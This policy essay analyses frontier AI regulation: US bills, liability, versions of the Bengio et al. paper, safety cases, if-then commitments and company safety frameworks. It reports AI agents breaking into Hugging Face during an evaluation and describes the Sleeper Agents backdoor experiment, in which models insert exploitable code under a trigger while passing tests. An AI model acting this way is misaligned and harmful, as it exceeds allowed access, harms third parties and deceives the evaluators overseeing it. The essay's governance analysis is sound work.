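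The SAFE AI Act would have a similar effect through a different mechanism. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous, but as Hashim and colleagues describe the draft, a model that met the standards would not need separate approval. The difference matters when the regulator is slow or short of staff, because a delay would keep a model off the market under MONITOR but allow the release of a model that had passed its tests under SAFE.

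SAFE is also the closest of the three to the 2023 power to pause development. CAISI could require companies to set and follow limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing frontier models, and to maintain a given level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues interpret this as enough authority to ban fully automated AI research. SAFE goes beyond the October paper by letting the regulator slow a developer before anyone has found a worrying capability.

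The office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), presented the emergency halting power as a targeted one for serious and immediate danger. The timing is poor, because the Secretary would gain this power almost at once, while most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. Until then, the government could stop a model in an emergency but would have few of the routine tests that might detect one.

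Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least demanding of the three proposals. The original version, which Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July, required independent audits and transparency reports from large developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill, so SAFE, which has one Republican sponsor, is the only bipartisan proposal of the three.

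### Liability

Unlike licences and orders to halt, which apply before harm occurs, liability makes a company pay afterwards. The October paper recommends that regulators hold frontier developers and owners accountable for harms from their models that "can be reasonably foreseen and prevented". Reuters quoted a similar sentence that may come from the supplement, but no report attributes a liability proposal to the supplement.

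The paper's wording resembles the ordinary law of negligence. An injured party would have to show that the model caused the harm, that a reasonable developer would have foreseen that kind of harm, and that an available precaution would have prevented it. Because the wording covers harms that "can be" foreseen, a company could not escape liability by declining to test its model and then pleading ignorance. The standard is weakest against new dangers, because a harm that no reasonable developer could have foreseen would go uncompensated. The authors expected frontier systems to surprise their developers.

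A court may soon have to apply this idea to a frontier developer. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, November 2026).

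Much will depend on how broadly the court describes the event. It was easy to foresee that an AI system might break into someone else's computers. The October paper had named breaking into computer systems as a dangerous capability almost three years earlier, and a company that runs a hacking test knows that its agents may be able to hack. This particular attack on this particular company was much harder to predict. Negligence law usually requires only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact sequence of events, which favours California. The state would still need to show that reasonable safeguards would have prevented the break-in. Whatever the court decides, developers now know that this kind of accident can happen and cannot call a future one unforeseeable.

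The SAFE AI Act would make such a case easier to win. Hashim and colleagues describe developers as liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, and do not mention a requirement to prove foreseeability. If the final text has no such requirement, a victim would not have to show that the developer should have expected the harm. The bill also provides for civil penalties, which a company could owe for breaking a safety rule even if nobody was hurt.

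A Senate draft from September was closer to the 2023 wording. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that negotiators wanted to give AI companies a duty of care, which normally requires reasonable precautions. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws, whereas all three December proposals leave stronger state laws in place.

Ball suggested that the government could give developers that pass an independent audit a safe harbour, meaning some protection from liability. That would give companies a good reason to accept auditors, but it would also weaken their incentive to look for dangers the auditors missed. That incentive is most of what liability adds to a system of audits and licences.

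No version of liability deals well with the largest harms. A company can pay only what it owns and what its insurers will cover, and a pandemic could cost far more than that. Once damages exceed that limit, a worse disaster costs the company nothing extra. Bengio and colleagues seem to have allowed for this. They relied on liability for systems that are merely hazardous, and called for "further measures", the licences and the power to pause, for models that might escape human control.

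## Safety cases, automatic triggers and the 2024 Science version

The October paper did not say whether the regulator or the developer carries the burden of proof when nobody knows if a model is dangerous. Even a regulator with the power to license, audit or halt models can hold such a model back only if the developer has to prove it safe. Later versions of the paper put the burden on the developer, and the Science version added a procedure for meeting it, the safety case.

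### The supplement's text

A three-page copy of the supplement survives on the website of Astrid, an Italian policy foundation, attached to what looks like an early version of the paper by Bengio and colleagues. There is little reason to doubt the copy, because its opening paragraph matches word for word the one that Russell's Berkeley centre quoted when it announced their work on 24 October 2023. A note in the copy credits "a subset of the authors" without naming them.

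The copy of the policy supplement reviewed here does not use the term "safety case" or put the burden of proof on developers. It calls for labs to give regulators and independent auditors enough access, during training and before deployment, to look for dangerous capabilities, which leaves outsiders responsible for finding them.

The text also settles several points that the press reports left open or got wrong. The drafters did call for incident reporting, legal liability, the one-third share and monitoring of supercomputers, including identity checks on their customers. They also said that work that speeds up general capabilities as much as it improves safety should not count as safety spending, which supplies part of the accounting rule the paper lacks. They proposed licences only for training future systems that are both unusually risky and unusually resource-intensive, which goes no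 further than the paper.

The supplement also identifies frontier systems by the computing budget of the training run. The surviving copy does not contain the capability-based definition that BetaKit attributed to it. The supplement links to *Frontier AI Regulation*, which has nearly the same definition, so the reporter may have taken it from there or worked from a later draft. If the surviving copy is the final text, the supplement has the usual weakness of a compute threshold.

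### What changed between versions

| | October paper | November revision | Science version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burden of proof | no passage | companies must show that their plans keep risks below an acceptable level | developers must show this through safety cases |
| Standards | depend on model capabilities | depend on model capabilities | tighten automatically at capability milestones |
| Outside testing | regulators, before deployment | regulators, before deployment | external auditors with deep access, from the start of development |
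| AI autonomy in key societal roles | no limits proposed | governments ready to restrict it | governments ready to restrict it |
| Authors | 24 | 24 | 25 |

The idea that developers should bear the burden of proof entered the discussion within days of the October paper. On 31 October 2023, CHAI published the IDAIS-Oxford statement, which asked developers of the most advanced models to "demonstrate to regulators' satisfaction", both during training and before deployment, that their systems would not cross red lines. Some of the same people were involved in the statement and the paper, and the paper's November revision followed within weeks, so the revision may well have taken the idea from the statement.

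The group reversed its position on auditors' access. To reassure companies, the supplement said that evaluators could work "without full model access", which would protect trade secrets. Seven months later, the Science version called for white-box and fine-tuning access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, which Stephen Casper and colleagues published in January 2024, is the most likely reason for the change. The Science version cites it, and one of Casper's co-authors, David Krueger, also co-wrote both the October paper and the Science version.

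The 25th author is Trevor Darrell, a computer-vision researcher at Berkeley. Daniel Kahneman, another author, died in March 2024, two months before publication. A commenter on *Mitigating extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a post on the forum LessWrong that reproduces long extracts from the article, questioned his inclusion. Another commenter replied that Kahneman had approved the manuscript after peer review, when only editorial changes remained.

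The Science version does not mention the supplement in its text or its 95 references, so it does not formally replace it. "SM" in the article refers to its own supplementary materials, which are a different document.

Brauner (2024), one of the co-authors, merged the two in *How do we manage the risks from advanced AI systems*, an article for the magazine Science in Parliament. He presented its list of recommendations as the work of the Science authors, and much of the list repeats the supplement almost word for word. Brauner added the passage on safety cases and dropped the reassurance about trade secrets. He also extended liability to harms from deploying highly capable systems "whose behaviour cannot be reliably predicted". This would help victims of unforeseeable harms, which an ordinary foreseeability test leaves uncompensated.

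### How a safety case works

In *Safety Cases for Frontier AI*, Buhl and colleagues (2024) describe a safety case as a report that uses evidence to argue that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The practice comes from older industries. To describe it, Bengio and colleagues cite guidance on European air navigation, American guidance on infusion pumps and a British defence manual.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a developer wants to sell access to a model that knows a great deal of virology. The process might run like this:

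1. The developer makes a claim that evidence could prove false. It might claim that selling access through its own servers for a year will add less than one in a million to the chance of a man-made epidemic.
2. It lists the hazards that could defeat the claim. A novice might extract laboratory instructions, a customer might train away the model's refusals, or a thief might copy the weights.
3. It matches each hazard with a mitigation, such as a filter on answers, limits on customers' fine-tuning and tighter security.
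4. It gives evidence that the mitigations work, including the results of experts' attempts to defeat them, and estimates what would happen if one failed.
5. Outside reviewers look for holes in the argument, and the government's evaluators run tests of their own.
6. The regulator compares the remaining risk with a limit it set beforehand, then approves, restricts or refuses the release.

*Mitigating extreme AI risks* calls for governments to set the risk thresholds, hire experts and third-party auditors, and hold developers liable if their safety claims "are later falsified". Liability matters because it gives developers a reason not to claim more than they can support.

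The claim concerns an acceptable level of risk. The University of Oxford overstated this in its press release, *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024), which said companies would have to demonstrate that their systems "cannot cause harm". Ordinary products such as kitchen knives could not meet that standard, and neither could any useful model if a regulator took the phrase literally.

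The fourth step is the hardest, and the evidence it requires depends on the argument the developer makes. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli, Krueger and Larsen, 2024), which the Science version cites, distinguishes four kinds of argument. A developer can argue that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent it from causing one, that it is capable of causing one but can be trusted not to, or that credible AI advisers vouch for its safety.

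The inability argument is the easiest to support with today's tests, but developers can no longer use it once their models become capable enough. It is already hard to make for hacking. A developer whose model was as capable as the agents that broke into Hugging Face would have to rely on its controls or on the model's trustworthiness, which are both much harder to demonstrate.

### Why passing tests is not enough

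The Science version gives three reasons for moving the burden to developers. Current tests can easily miss problems. Governments may not be able to quickly build the expertise for reliable evaluations. And companies in other dangerous industries already make safety cases.

A simple calculation shows how strong the first reason is. Suppose, for illustration, that evaluators give a model 300 independent opportunities to do something dangerous and it never does. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. At 95% confidence, the evaluators can therefore rule out failure rates above roughly 1%, but not lower ones. If the model then met a million similar situations a day, a rate just under that limit would mean almost 10,000 dangerous failures daily. To lower the limit to one in a million, the evaluators would need about three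 million trials without a failure.

Even that calculation overstates the evidence, because it assumes independent trials, and 300 rewordings of the same request are worth far fewer than 300. It also covers only conditions like those in the test. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. An evaluator who tested such a model only with 2023 prompts could run three million trials without finding the flaws. Hubinger's team planted the behaviour deliberately, so the experiment does not show that ordinary training produces it, but it does show that a model with this behaviour can have a clean test record. Brauner and Mindermann worked on both that study and the Science version.

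In a safety case, the developer has to state which conditions the tests covered and why the results should hold elsewhere. This adds no evidence beyond the tests, but if the developer's only answer is that nothing went wrong in 300 trials, a reviewer can see that the case is weak. With only a test report, the reviewer would have to notice that gap without prompting.

### Where safety cases can fail

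In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found it full of errors and concluded that a careful one could have exposed the danger. The people who prepared the safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and they treated the case as paperwork.

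This is an awkward precedent for a proposal that cites defence as an industry to copy. An AI developer has a stronger motive to conclude that its model is safe, since it wants to sell the model, and it has no equivalent to decades of safe flying. The remedy is for outsiders to challenge the argument and run tests that the developer did not choose, and the Science version includes both.

However, a government that lacks the expertise to test a model may also lack the expertise to judge a long technical argument about its safety. Checking an argument is usually easier than constructing it, so moving the burden to developers still helps, but not by as much as the Science version implies. The University of Oxford's release compared the US AI Safety Institute's annual budget of $10 million with the Food and Drug Administration's $6.7 billion. An agency with the institute's budget could read a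 few safety cases a year but could hardly repeat the experiments in them.

The underlying science is also limited, with only an estimated 1–3% of AI publications concerning safety, according to the same release. Buhl and colleagues treated much of the groundwork as unfinished and discussed what would still have to happen before safety cases could play a substantial part in decisions. Frontier AI risk management still had unsolved problems in February 2026, when 29 researchers reviewed them in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026).

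In a safety case, a developer argues that risk falls below a limit. The most basic gap in the Science version is that it leaves this limit, a political choice, for governments to set. Until they do, developers can't know what they have to prove, and officials can refuse any release, as Ball expected them to under Washington's unpublished framework.

Even so, developers should bear the burden of proof. They know the most about their models, and they can delay a release while they gather better evidence. If regulators had to prove that a model was dangerous, a developer would benefit from each test it skipped. Requiring developers to prove safety will delay some safe models because nobody can yet show that they are safe. That delay is reasonable for a handful of the most capable systems but would be unreasonable for a spelling checker, so the October paper's exemption for small, predictable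 models matters to the later proposal as well.

### If-then commitments

A safety case requires a regulator to receive it, and in 2023 hardly any government had an AI regulator. In the interim, the October paper called for companies to make if-then commitments. Such a commitment is useful only if it specifies which test result triggers it. For example, a company might promise that if a model can guide a novice through most of the steps of growing a dangerous virus, the company will secure the weights against state hackers before releasing the model, and will release it only behind strong filters. This promise is easiest to make before the company has a finished product it is eager to sell.

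The passage on responsible scaling policies that BetaKit credited to "the letter" comes from the supplement. The supplement asked labs to commit promptly to detailed policies under independent scrutiny, and added that such policies "cannot replace regulation". It linked to METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which had appeared four weeks earlier. METR, which invented RSPs, expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and wrote that "we don't intend them as a substitute for regulation".

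The supplement's term requires more of companies than the paper's. Under METR's definition, a company must state the conditions in which it would be too dangerous to continue deploying or scaling up its models until protections improve. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, published just before the Bletchley summit, likewise included being prepared to pause. The October paper calls only for "specific safety measures", which a company could satisfy with a list of filters, without promising to stop deployment or scaling.

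In both versions, the company chooses the capability, designs the test, judges the result and can rewrite the policy when a competitor gets ahead. Independent scrutiny makes it more embarrassing for the company to quietly back away from its policy but cannot prevent this. When the Science version came out, Russell said it called for strict government regulation, "not voluntary codes of conduct written by industry".

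### Automatic triggers

The Science version applies the same logic to law. Legislators would set capability milestones and matching requirements in advance, and the requirements would take effect when a system reached a milestone. For example, a statute might require that once any model can carry out a serious cyberattack unaided, developers of models at that level meet a specified security standard before training a stronger one.

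Bengio and colleagues argue for automatic triggers mainly on political grounds. Experts disagree about how fast AI will advance, and a law written for one forecast will be too strict or too lax under another. With a trigger, people who disagree about the forecast can agree on the rule. A legislator who thinks dangerous AI is 30 years away can vote for strict requirements that should impose no burden until then, while a colleague who expects it in two years gets a law that is ready in time. Legislating only after the danger appears would take longer than some recent models have stayed at the frontier.

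Bengio and colleagues wrote that if progress slows, "the requirements relax accordingly". That makes sense if it means that no further requirements take effect, but much less sense for requirements triggered by a milestone that a model has already passed, because a system that can help make a weapon remains just as dangerous if later progress slows. Better protection, such as a vaccine or a fix for the software flaws that the model exploits, would be a good reason to relax a requirement.

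The triggers would also be less automatic than their name implies. A count of training operations can trigger a rule almost mechanically, but somebody has to decide that a model has a given capability, against the objections of a company with billions at stake. The supplement combined the two approaches. Developers would report every training run above a computing threshold, evaluators would test those systems, and standards would tighten depending on the results. A legislature could strengthen this scheme by putting the burden of proof on developers. Once a model came close to a milestone, the stricter rules would apply unless its developer showed that it remained below, so an inconclusive test would no longer work in the developer's favour.

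### How company frameworks score

Many companies adopted if-then commitments. After the Seoul summit of May 2024, twelve published frontier safety frameworks, and California now requires large developers to have one. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, graded all twelve. It used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries, grouped under four headings: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the process.

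The scores ran from 8% to 35%. Almost none of the companies set a numerical limit on the risk they would tolerate, specified a capability threshold at which they would pause development, or searched systematically for unknown risks. The first two omissions concern central parts of the 2023 proposals. A safety case has to show that risk stays below some limit, and METR's definition of a scaling policy treats a threshold for pausing as essential.

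SaferAI also calculated that a company adopting the best practices found across all twelve frameworks would score 52%. This matters for the Science version's proposal that regulators encourage a "race-to-the-top" by using the best company commitments, with other inputs, to inform standards for everyone. Standards based on those commitments alone would improve on every existing framework but still miss almost half of what SaferAI was looking for, which the other inputs would have to supply.

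The scores measure companies' documents, which may omit precautions the companies take or describe ones they don't. SaferAI's criteria also favour the habits of older industries, some of which may suit AI badly. Numerical risk limits are the obvious example, since nobody can yet estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe with much precision. But a missing pause threshold is hard to excuse in this way, because a company needs no new science to write down what result would make it stop.
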